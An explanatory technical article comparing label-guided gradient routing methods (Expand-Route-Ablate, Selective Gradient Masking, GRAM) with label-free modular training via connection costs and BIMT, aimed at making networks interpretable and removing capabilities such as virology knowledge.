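# Label-guided localization versus label-free modular training for interpretable neural networks

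## Two ways to shape a network's inside, and two uses for the result

Label-guided localization and label-free modular training are two ways to give a neural network a more orderly internal structure while it learns. In label-guided localization, labels on the training data determine which parts of the network learn from which examples. Label-free modular training penalizes or forbids connections, so that modular or sparse structure forms without anyone specifying what any part is for. Researchers want such structure so they can follow how a network arrives at its outputs and remove a dangerous ability without damaging its other abilities. No published experiment appears to have trained both kinds of network on the same data and compared them, so any comparison must rely on models that differ in size, task and training text.

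### Parameters, gradients and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training computes the loss on a batch of text, works backward through the calculation to get the gradient, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating these steps many thousands of times.

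This procedure doesn't reward an organized internal structure. It adjusts a weight whenever doing so helps with the current text, so it may adjust the same weight first for a cooking column and then for a paper on influenza.

Most modern language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, through a wide row of neurons that each respond to some weighted combination of the numbers in the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

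$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the tokens' starting representation plus everything the heads and MLPs have added since. We can therefore ask what a single component contributed. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means disabling the component by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and seeing what gets worse.

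### Why ordinary training leaves the inside hard to read

A network would be easy to read if each neuron stood for one thing, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that reacts to the way a date is written in one passage, and to pieces of computer code, cities or other proper names in others. Researchers call this polysemanticity. One concept may also be spread thinly over many neurons.

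The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the color red or a dog's snout.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in a very small network that had only two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

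This packing causes interference. The five directions overlap, so when one feature is active, its neighbors look slightly active too. If features are rare, two of them are seldom active together, and the network can filter out the faint false signals. Large networks have far more room for this packing than the toy model did, because only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of $n$ dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A fact about how herpesviruses lie dormant is irrelevant to nearly every sentence on the internet, so one would expect its feature to share neurons with unrelated features.

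Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. Whatever the cause, anyone who looks for virology neuron by neuron will find neurons that also serve other functions, and deleting them will remove those functions too.

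To explain a network's behavior, researchers therefore look for a circuit, the subset of its units and connections that carries out one behavior. At the finest grain, each node is a single unit or channel (such as one entry in the residual stream), and each edge is a single nonzero weight joining two nodes. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary network are nonzero, so a circuit of this kind can be too large for anyone to understand.

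### Modular wiring and modular function

"Modular" can describe how a network is wired or what its parts do. A network is structurally modular if its units fall into groups with dense connections inside them and few between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a division of the neurons into groups $X_1,\ldots,X_k$ by the normalized cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

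Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all connections attached to its neurons. A low score means the groups are well separated. The score is calculated only from the weights, so it does not depend on what the groups compute.

Functional modularity means that each group does one job. The classic test for this is double dissociation, a method from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second part does the opposite.

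It is tempting to suppose that modular wiring brings modular function along with it. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this on a network made of two halves, each with 100 neurons and each shown its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if the two were both odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The task invites a division of labor, since each half can recognize its own digit and needs to tell the other half only whether that digit is odd. The experimenters varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually existed, and measured structural modularity as

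$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate ones. They also measured in three ways how far each half had specialized in its own digit. On two of the measures specialization began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, with fewer than about one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections in place. On the third it did not rise much until about 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, which most people would call a strongly modular network, the halves showed little or no specialization. By the formula, about 18 percent of the cross-connections were then present, and that was evidently plenty for the two halves to become entangled. These thresholds come from one small network and one task, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers in a transformer. But a single case is enough to show that tidy wiring does not guarantee a tidy division of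 labor.

Functions can also be separable when the wiring doesn't show it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) examined recurrent networks that had learned eleven cognitive tasks. In one type of network, knocking out the neurons most associated with each of two tasks produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). When the researchers rotated the axes of the neural activity space and knocked out directions along the new axes, the score rose to 0.37, and a less restricted change of axes gave 0.47. The two functions were already fairly separate, but along directions that did not line up with individual neurons. Finding those directions required examples labeled by task, so the labels were used after training instead of during it. The evidence for language models is weaker because the researchers judged the separation of grammar from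 meaning by which sentences lay close together in each subspace, and did not damage the model to measure what it could no longer do.

### One model that has learned virology

Suppose a developer wants a language model that is good at biology in general but lacks the detailed knowledge of viruses that might help someone build a weapon. The forget set is the data for the capability the developer wants to remove, here virology text. The retain set is the data on which the model must still perform well, here everything else.

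The obvious approach is data filtering, which leaves the forget set out of training and is the usual standard for judging other removal methods. Filtering requires someone to decide where virology ends and neighboring subjects begin, which is difficult. In an experiment on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter, which drops only the biology articles, with a strict one that also drops medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The weak filter leaves in a lot of material from which a model could learn biology, while the strict one removes much that a developer would want to keep.

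Label-guided localization keeps the virology text in and controls which part of the model learns from it. Its main method, gradient routing, masks the learning signal according to each example's label. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested it on a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters. They used crude labels, picking 20 tokens, including "virus", "pathogens" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from those tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. These 640 neurons are the routed region, and the developer knows its location before training starts, having chosen it.

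A label-free method would train on the same text without marking any of it as virology. The developer might add a connection cost, which is a training penalty on the number, size or length of connections, or might impose weight sparsity by holding most weights at exactly zero. The model may well form a compact virology group, because spreading the subject across the network would take connections that these methods penalize or remove. Or it may split virology between a group for cell biology and a group for medicine, or form groups around something like sentence structure, with virology in all of them. The developer has to look for a virology group after training and may not find one.

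The advantage of label-free training is that nobody needs to have thought of virology beforehand. Barez and colleagues draw a related contrast between models built around concepts people specified in advance and models under purely structural constraints such as sparsity. They suggest that methods geared to discovery may be more useful for safety work, where the worry is often a failure no one has foreseen.

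### Reading a capability and deleting it

Inspection means checking whether a person can follow how the network computes a behavior. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned Python code with most of their weights held at zero. In one of these models, the circuit that decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to fit in a diagram on one page. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another registers which type it was, and an attention head carries the type forward to the place where the string ends. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits at its average value, but performance collapsed when they ablated the circuits instead.

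Targeted removal should lower performance on the forget set, leave performance on the retain set unchanged, and withstand attempts to undo it. Researchers check the last criterion with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model on a little forget data and measure how fast the capability returns. Many methods that suppress a capability after training do badly on this test because a handful of examples brings the capability back.

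Researchers can remove a capability from a network without understanding how it works. In the virology model, the masks determine where learning happens but don't constrain how the 640 neurons compute, so superposition can occur inside the routed region as easily as anywhere else. A researcher could know that the region holds virology and still not know how the model gets from a question about influenza to an answer about vaccines. Cloud and colleagues accept this, and hold that developers do not need to understand the whole system if they can control the mechanisms behind a limited set of safety-critical properties.

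Labeling a region also doesn't ensure that it can be removed cleanly. When Cloud and colleagues ablated theirs, loss rose by 1.69 on a set of hazardous biology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web text, so the ablation initially did more damage to what they wanted to keep. The intended pattern appeared only after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for 32 steps. After they then retrained it on two of the hazardous texts, loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Routing had directed the learning to a chosen region, but they still had to test whether that region did only the intended job.

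A readable circuit can be just as hard to delete. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the other 32 presumably serve some purpose elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes in the circuit kept a single meaning across all the training text while others did not, and that in more complex tasks the concepts were often spread across nodes that also performed other tasks. The collapse after ablation shows that the model needs these circuits for the tasks in question, but it doesn't show that deleting them would leave the model's other Python abilities intact.

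Suppose the virology model has a fully legible circuit for working out how a virus spreads, with one node for "enters human cells". If the model also uses that node when it deals with bacteria or cancer drugs, deleting it will make the model worse at medicine, however well everyone understands the node. Inspection would at least reveal the extra edges and so warn of the damage, but the node would still be shared. Where a wanted capability really depends on an unwanted one, there may be no way to remove the unwanted capability without harming the wanted one.

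Deleting a readable circuit may also fail to remove the behavior. Barez and colleagues caution that an identified mechanism may be only one of several that produce the same behavior, and that even confirming a mechanism by experiment does not guarantee reliable control.

Inspection does matter to removal in one respect, which is checking that the capability is gone. A behavioral test can show that a capability is present, but a model's failure to display it does not show that it is absent, and Barez and colleagues count verifying absence among the tasks that require looking inside the model. A developer who has deleted a block that nobody can interpret has to rely on relearning tests and other attempts to bring the capability back, and these can fail even when some of the virology knowledge remains.

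## How to route labelled data into chosen parameters

To route virology into its own part of a network, a developer first chooses whether to label single tokens, whole documents or domains (all text from a given source). They then reserve a region they are willing to delete later, which may be existing neurons, attention heads or newly added modules. Next they write a mask for each class of data, a set of numbers that sets how much of the learning signal reaches each part of the network. Training is otherwise unchanged. Afterwards the developer ablates the region and often fine-tunes the remaining network on a little ordinary text to repair the damage.

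Published versions of the method differ mainly in where they apply the mask and which parts of the network they run on which data.

### The routed derivative

A network and its loss form a graph of small calculations. Write $v$ for one node of the graph and $\mathrm{child}(v)$ for the nodes that take its output as an input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds how much $v$ affects the loss by adding up its effects through each of its children. Cloud and colleagues put a weight $\alpha$ on every edge in that sum and let the weight depend on the training example. The routed derivative $g_i(v)$, meaning the signal that reaches $v$ on example $i$, is then

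$$g_i(v) = \sum_{u \in \mathrm{child}(v)} \alpha_i(v,u)\; g_i(u)\; \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The calculation starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works backward. If every $\alpha$ equals 1, the formula gives ordinary backpropagation. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along that edge, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the gradient, so the parameters behind the edge move in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

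Only the backward calculation changes. In code, a neuron with output $a$ and mask $m$ passes on

$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The two terms add up to $a$ whatever $m$ is, so the forward pass (the calculation that turns input into prediction) comes out exactly as it would without masks. Every part of the network still contributes to every prediction, and the masks affect only which parts change afterward.

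Storing a separate weight for every example and every edge would take a lot of memory, so in practice developers write one mask for each class of data, such as the forget set and the retain set, and apply it at a few layers. The extra multiplications add almost no compute compared with the rest of training.

### A network with two weights

A network small enough to work out by hand shows most of what routing does. Its output is $y = (w_1 + w_2)x$, with input $x = 1$ and a target of 1. The weights start at $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$, and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.5. The developer plans to delete $w_2$ after training.

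We first take one ordinary step. The output is 0.3, so the gradient for each weight is $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$, and each weight rises by 0.35. That gives $w_1 = 0.55$ and $w_2 = 0.45$, so the output is now 1. Deleting $w_2$ leaves an output of 0.55, which is more than half of the answer.

If we start again but label the example and route it to $w_2$ alone, each step halves the remaining error, so $w_2$ moves to 0.45, 0.625, 0.7125 and so on toward 0.8. Deleting $w_2$ then leaves only $w_1$, which is still at its starting value of 0.2.

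Suppose an unlabeled example of the same kind appears once $w_2$ has reached 0.8. No mask applies to it, so both weights can change. But the output is already $0.2 + 0.8 = 1$, so the error and both gradients are zero, and $w_1$ stays the same. This is absorption, the tendency of a routed region to take up related learning from unlabeled examples. Cloud and colleagues proposed the same explanation for large networks. They suggested that routing a limited set of examples builds features in the region that are useful for a wider range of text. Those features then reduce the error on related unlabeled text, which weakens the training signal for learning them in the rest of the network.

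If the unlabeled example comes first, the result is different. It takes the ordinary step, to 0.55 and 0.45, and brings the error to zero. The labeled examples that follow have nothing left to teach, so routing them has no effect, and deleting $w_2$ leaves 0.55. The 0.35 that $w_1$ gained is leakage, which is learning from forget data that ends up outside the region. Between these two extremes, an unlabeled example that arrives after $k$ routed steps leaves

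$$w_1 = 0.2 + \frac{0.35}{2^k}$$

which is 0.375 after one routed step and about 0.21 after five. Almost all the leakage happens early, before the region has learned the subject. A transformer won't follow this formula, because its parts are not interchangeable as these two weights are, and because ordinary text keeps changing the parameters outside the region. It does suggest that a developer with a few reliable labels would do well to use them near the start of training.

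A module left out of the forward pass cannot absorb anything, as the two-weight network also shows. If $w_2$ is 0.8 as before but is switched off while the unlabeled example runs, the output is 0.2. The error is large, so $w_1$ rises to 0.6 in one step and moves toward 1 with more such examples. Although $w_2$ already stored the answer, it contributed nothing to the prediction and so could not reduce the error.

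Cloud and colleagues made this argument about DEMix, an earlier design that gives each domain its own expert (a separate MLP in each layer) and runs only the expert that matches the text. An unlabeled virology document goes to the general expert, which can't use what the virology expert has learned and so has to learn virology itself. In their comparison, deleting the expert for the data to be forgotten worked only when every document in that data was labeled.

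### Expand, Route, Ablate

The procedure that Cloud and colleagues used for language models is named after its three steps. They first tried it on a 28-million-parameter transformer trained to write children's stories. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, about a fifth of the data.

The researchers added 64 neurons with random starting weights to the MLP in each of the first five of the model's eight layers, then trained the whole model from scratch on all the stories. The new neurons received the full gradient from every token, while the original neurons in those five layers received a gradient that depended on the token. Within forget stories, the researchers set the strength of routing by comparing how often each token occurs in the forget set and in the retain set, on a scale from 0 (full routing) to 1 (ordinary training). "Tree",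 which occurs only in forget stories, got 0. "Bird", which is about four times as common in forget stories as in the others, got 0.585, and "water" got 0.993. After training, they deleted the added neurons and fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

Full routing here multiplied the gradient to the original neurons by −0.75 instead of blocking it, so the original neurons moved away from predicting "tree" while the new ones moved toward it. The two-weight network shows how this can go too far. If $w_1$ receives −0.75 times its gradient, the first step takes it from 0.2 to about −0.06. The output still approaches 1, but only as $w_1$ falls to −1.9 and $w_2$ rises to 2.9. Deleting $w_2$ then leaves −1.9, much further from the target than where $w_1$ started.

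Cloud and colleagues speculated that their models contained a similar "internal tug of war", and worried that this, rather than localization, might explain why forget loss rose after ablation. Their preliminary measurements suggested otherwise. Compared with a model trained only on retain stories, the ablated model had higher loss on unrouted forget tokens and lower loss on routed ones. In a real network, training on ordinary text also pulls the original neurons back, which doesn't happen in the two-weight network.

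A more practical weakness is that ordinary text also trains the new neurons, because the mask for retain data lets the gradient flow everywhere. Those neurons therefore learn some general skills, which the model loses when the developer deletes them. This probably contributed to the virology model's poor performance on ordinary text before it was repaired.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which changes where the mask is applied. In an MLP layer, the weight matrix $W_1$ carries information from the residual stream into the neurons, and $W_2$ writes the neurons' outputs back to the stream. Expand, Route, Ablate masks activation gradients at the neurons' outputs, between the two matrices. This protects $W_1$ for neurons outside the region, but the backward signal reaches $W_2$ before it reaches the mask,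 so forget data still updates $W_2$. The mask also stops gradients from passing back through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients of parameters that should learn from the text.

The leak appears in the small network if a second weight $v = 1$ follows $w_1$, so that $y = v w_1 x + w_2 x$. If we block the gradient at the output of $w_1$ and route a labeled example, $w_1$ stays at 0.2 as intended. However, the gradient for $v$ is $-0.7 \times 0.2 = -0.14$, and it is not blocked. One step raises $v$ to 1.07, so the branch outside the region now outputs 0.214.

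SGTM masks parameter gradients instead. It computes every gradient in full, then sets those for parameters outside the region to zero just before the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) takes its step. The routed region gets the same gradient it would have had in ordinary training, and forget data cannot update $W_2$ outside the region. The region includes part of every layer. In the Wikipedia model, that part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons, together with the weights attached to them.

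On the Wikipedia task, the older activation-level version finished with losses that a weakly filtered model had reached after a fifth of its training. Comparing that version with SGTM doesn't isolate the effect of the mask's position, because SGTM also masked more layers. A more informative test let forget data update $W_2$ and the matching matrix in the attention heads, but otherwise left SGTM unchanged. The resulting model retained somewhat more general knowledge but had a worse trade-off between retaining and forgetting.

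SGTM also handles ordinary text differently. It sorts training data into three classes, so a developer can apply the retain label only to text they are confident about and leave doubtful text unlabeled.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Updates the routed region? | Updates the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget data | Normal | Gradients outside the region set to zero | Yes | No |
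| Unlabeled data | Normal | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Confident retain data | Routed region switched off | Normal | No | Yes |

The last row addresses the damage that ablation does. On confident retain data, SGTM sets the region's parameters to zero before the model makes its prediction, so the rest of the network has to learn to work without them before the developer deletes the region permanently. The region needs no mask of its own in this row. With $W_1$ and $W_2$ at zero inside the region, its neurons output nothing and pass no signal back, so both matrices get a gradient of zero there.

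SGTM needs only a modest amount of confident retain data. On Wikipedia, the researchers put a random tenth of the articles outside the biology category into this class and left the rest unlabeled. A larger share would train the network more with the region off, but it would also leave less unlabeled text for the region to absorb from. If a virology article is put in the confident retain class by mistake, the region is off while the model trains on it, so the rest of the network learns the virology, just as $w_1$ did when $w_2$ was switched off.

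### Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules

With a single region, a developer can offer a model with virology or a model without it. A developer who also wants to withhold cybersecurity from some users and nuclear physics from others needs a region for each. In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, described Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, which adds one small MLP per domain next to the main MLP in every layer. The output of a layer is

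$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the main MLP, called the core, and $E_2,\ldots,E_N$ are the domain modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 0 or 1, and $m_1$ is always 1. For a user cleared for virology but not cybersecurity, the developer turns on the virology module and leaves the cybersecurity module off. Four domain modules allow 16 combinations from one training run. The main experiment used a model with about 800 million parameters and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

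On a batch of virology text, GRAM runs the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core and the rest of the shared network only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$. SGTM in effect fixes this probability at zero, so its region has to learn everything in the forget data that the shared parameters do not already supply, including ordinary facts about how scientific papers are written. A higher $p_{\text{as}}$ lets the shared parameters learn some of these ordinary facts, but they also learn some virology.

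A sweep on a small model trained on children's stories shows the trade-off. Roland and colleagues report the results as compute ratios, where 0.9 means that an ordinary model reached the same loss after nine tenths of its training.

| Probability of updating the core | Core text | Domain with its module on | Domain with its module off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

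A developer wants high values in the first two columns and a low value in the third, but raising $p_{\text{as}}$ increases all three. Roland and colleagues recommend setting $p_{\text{as}}$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

The second setting, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is the probability that GRAM switches on one randomly chosen domain module during a batch of core text and updates it along with the core, which always runs. Without this, the modules are never trained on core text, and turning one on makes the model worse at it. At $p_{\text{cr}} = 0$, the compute ratio on core text was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were around 0.93. At 1, the core depended on having a module on, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all modules off. The recommended range is 0.2 to 0.5.

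This setting plays roughly the same role in GRAM as switching off the region does in SGTM, because both train the network in the conditions it will meet after deployment. In SGTM, the region is simply absent after deployment. GRAM's core has to work both with and without modules, which is harder, and one result is the fall from 0.98 to about 0.93 when all modules are off.

The type of module seems to matter less than the training rule. When Roland and colleagues replaced the small MLPs with low-rank adapters, compact add-on matrices that developers normally use for fine-tuning, the results hardly changed.

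GRAM's basic rules leave little opportunity for absorption because most modules are off on most batches. Roland and colleagues therefore added a rule to run and update the core and every module on unlabeled text. The virology module can then reduce the error on an unlabeled virology paper before the core learns from it.

### Evidence that absorption happens

The two-weight network shows that absorption is possible. The most direct evidence that it occurs in a language model comes from a bilingual experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The model learned from English children's stories and their Spanish translations, with Spanish as the forget set and every Spanish story labeled. After training, the researchers gave it test stories in both languages with no masks at all, and measured how strongly each story would have changed each set of parameters. Their measure was the relative gradient norm,

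$$\frac{|\nabla_\theta|}{|\theta|}$$

which divides the size of the gradient for a set of parameters by the size of the parameters themselves.

Spanish stories mainly updated the routed region, and English stories mainly updated the rest of the network. The region also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. No mask was directing the Spanish stories to any part of the network, so this pattern is what absorption predicts.

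The parameters outside the region received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English, so one might expect them to learn a good deal of Spanish. The researchers didn't measure the direction of the gradients, but they suggest that it matters as well as the size, so Spanish stories could be changing these parameters without teaching them much Spanish.

The measurement was also taken at an easy point in training, after the region had already learned Spanish from perfect labels. This corresponds to testing the small network after $w_2$ has reached 0.8. The measurement therefore doesn't capture how much leaks out earlier, while the region is still learning.

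A second measurement covers all of training. The researchers trained a model with a fifth of the Spanish stories unlabeled, about 144 million tokens, and then deleted the region. An ordinary model would need about 965,000 tokens of Spanish in its training data to predict Spanish equally well, so by this measure less than 1 percent of the unlabeled Spanish leaked. For data filtering the figure is 100 percent by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. The low figure is better evidence than the gradient norms that something like absorption protects the rest of the network, although it doesn't identify the mechanism. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate because it has its own vocabulary, so the result may not extend to a subject like virology, which shares most of its words and many of its ideas with the rest of biology.

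The evidence for absorption in GRAM is indirect. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM produced considerably more forgetting than data filtering did. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption, but say they have not verified that explanation.

Both experiments tested missing labels, not wrong ones. The unlabeled Spanish stories all went into SGTM's unlabeled class, and none into the confident retain class. In the GRAM experiment, the half of the data without labels was likewise identified as unlabeled, and every module was switched on for it. If a classifier labels a virology paper as ordinary text with high confidence, both methods will usually or always run that paper with the virology parameters off, and absorption can't help. A developer should therefore send uncertain documents to the unlabeled class and keep the retain label for text that almost certainly contains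 nothing from the forget set.

### Choices that go wrong

Labels on single tokens are easy to produce, but they ignore context. The list of 20 tokens for the virology model included "cell", "gene" and "DNA". Routing on "cell" sends some of what the model learns from sentences about cell phones and prison cells into a region that the developer will delete. A paragraph that explains how a disease spreads without using any listed word isn't routed at all. Absorption may compensate for such missed passages, but it doesn't correct the routing of irrelevant ones. Cloud and colleagues found token labels surprisingly effective, but still expect that some problems will need labels that take whole passages into account. Weighting tokens by frequency, as they did for the children's stories, reduces the harm from common words, although "cell" would presumably remain a problem in any corpus with a lot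 of biology.

Document labels use more context but introduce their own errors. The Wikipedia experiment gave each article only the category its classifier scored highest, so a medical article with three paragraphs on viral replication counted as medicine. With domain labels, a module may learn a source's formatting as well as its subject. Three of GRAM's four domains consisted largely or entirely of research papers, so a module could have lowered its loss just by learning how papers handle headings and citations. To avoid mistaking this for subject knowledge, Roland and colleagues added general research papers to the core data and processed them in the same way.

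The region can be too large or too small. If it is too small, it can't hold what the developer routes into it. Under SGTM's default settings, with 64 neurons per layer, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before ablation, about as good as an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less compute. That is harmless if the developer only wants the model with biology removed, but it defeats the purpose of keeping a full version for trusted users. With 256 neurons per layer, and with the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and $W_2$ open to updates from forget data, the shortfall dropped to 30 percent. Since the region grew and the masks loosened at the same time, a developer can't tell from this result which change to make first.

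A region that is too large can learn general skills, which the model then loses when the region is removed. When Roland and colleagues left half their data unlabeled, they had to shrink each module from a tenth of the width of an ordinary MLP to about an eightieth to get good performance. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that every module then trained on the unlabeled half, which was mostly ordinary text, and larger modules would have learned ordinary knowledge as readily as virology.

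The location of the region also matters. Cloud and colleagues tried routing to attention heads, but ablating those heads greatly reduced performance on the retain set, so they used MLP neurons instead. SGTM does include an attention head in each layer, which may work because the model is sometimes trained with the region switched off.

Mask strengths have no safe default. Cloud and colleagues multiplied the gradient to the original neurons by −0.75 for the children's stories and by almost zero (−0.00000005) for virology. They acknowledge that results are sensitive to the masks, the region and the choice of data to route, which makes it hard to balance forgetting against performance on everything else. They compare choosing masks to choosing a network architecture and recommend small trial runs.

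A developer can also make two errors when writing the code. The first concerns the optimizer. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative, which keeps a running average of past gradients, so a parameter can keep changing after a mask has set its current gradient to zero. GRAM avoids this by giving each module its own optimizer and running only the optimizers of the modules that the current batch should update.

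The second problem arises when a batch is too large for the hardware, so the developer processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients. If one piece contains virology and the next contains nuclear physics, adding their gradients before applying any mask makes the virology module learn from the nuclear physics as well. The gradients can't be separated once they are added, so the program has to mask each piece's gradient before adding it to the total.

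## How to induce modules with connection costs and clustering penalties

A developer who has no labels to route by can instead make connections expensive. The idea comes from biology.

### Why expensive wiring might produce modules

Longer nerve fibers take up more space, use more energy and delay signals more. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the pressure to save wiring helps explain why brains are modular. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) by evolving small simulated networks.

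Each network had eight inputs representing a small retina with a left and a right half. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the task was to detect whether both sides contained one. The obvious design checks each side separately and then combines the results. The researchers started with a population of 1,000 random networks and let it mutate and reproduce for 25,000 generations. In one condition, selection favored only correct answers. In the other, it also favored a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, although cost counted in only a quarter of selection decisions. They ran each condition 50 times.

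They scored the networks with a standard measure, also written $Q$ but calculated differently from Béna and Goodman's. It compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance, using the best division of the network into groups. The median $Q$ was 0.42 with a connection cost and 0.18 without. When they split each network into its two most separate groups, the left and right inputs fell into different groups in 56 percent of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without. The networks with a cost also performed slightly better. When the question changed from "both sides" to "either side", the networks with a cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those without.

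Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout, including non-modular ones, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Selecting only for correct answers therefore does not tend to favor modular designs, while selecting for low connection cost does. Random deletion was not enough, since modular networks still did not evolve when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them. In a follow-up, *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found that a connection cost also led to modules nested inside larger modules.

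One control experiment used a problem that can't be split into parts, because the answer depends on all eight inputs together. A connection cost still made the networks more modular, though by less than on problems that can be split. Modules in a network are therefore weak evidence that the task has matching parts.

### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Clune's networks had at most 14 hidden nodes and learned by mutation. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) applied the connection cost to networks trained by gradient descent, in a method called Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT).

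The first step is to give every neuron a position. Neurons in an ordinary network have none, since we can reorder the neurons in a layer, together with their weights, without changing the network's output or the usual penalties. BIMT spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line and stacks the lines one above another. A weight that joins a neuron at position $x$ to one at position $x'$ in the next layer then has length

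$$d = A\,|x - x'| + y_*$$

where $y_*$ is the gap between layers and $A$ sets how much sideways distance matters.

The second step is to add a penalty to the loss. Each weight costs its size times its length:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\sum d\,|w| + \sum y_*\,|b|\right)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and the $b$ are biases, the constants each neuron adds to its input. If $A = 0$, the penalty depends only on size, not distance. This is the widely used L1 penalty, which makes networks sparse but doesn't favor connections between particular neurons.

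Suppose $A$ and $y_*$ are both 1, so that each weight's penalty is its size times $d$, where $d$ is 1 plus the sideways distance the weight spans. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalty on a weight of 0.8 is $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ at distance 1 and $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ at distance 3. The penalty also determines which connections exist, because a weight will stay at zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the prediction loss at a rate of more than $\lambda d$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, that threshold is 0.02 at distance 1 and 0.04 at distance 3, so the longer connection has to reduce the loss at twice the rate.

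The third step is to swap neurons. If the weight of 0.8 starts at distance 3, gradient descent can reduce the weight but can't shorten the connection. Training would have to build a replacement between closer neurons while dismantling the original, and predictions might get worse along the way. BIMT instead swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, so the network computes exactly what it did before. If the swap shortens the connection from distance 3 to distance 1, it lowers the connection cost by 1.6. The swap also moves other weights, so if the second neuron has a weight of 0.1 that goes from distance 1 to distance 3, the connection cost of that weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the net reduction is 1.4.

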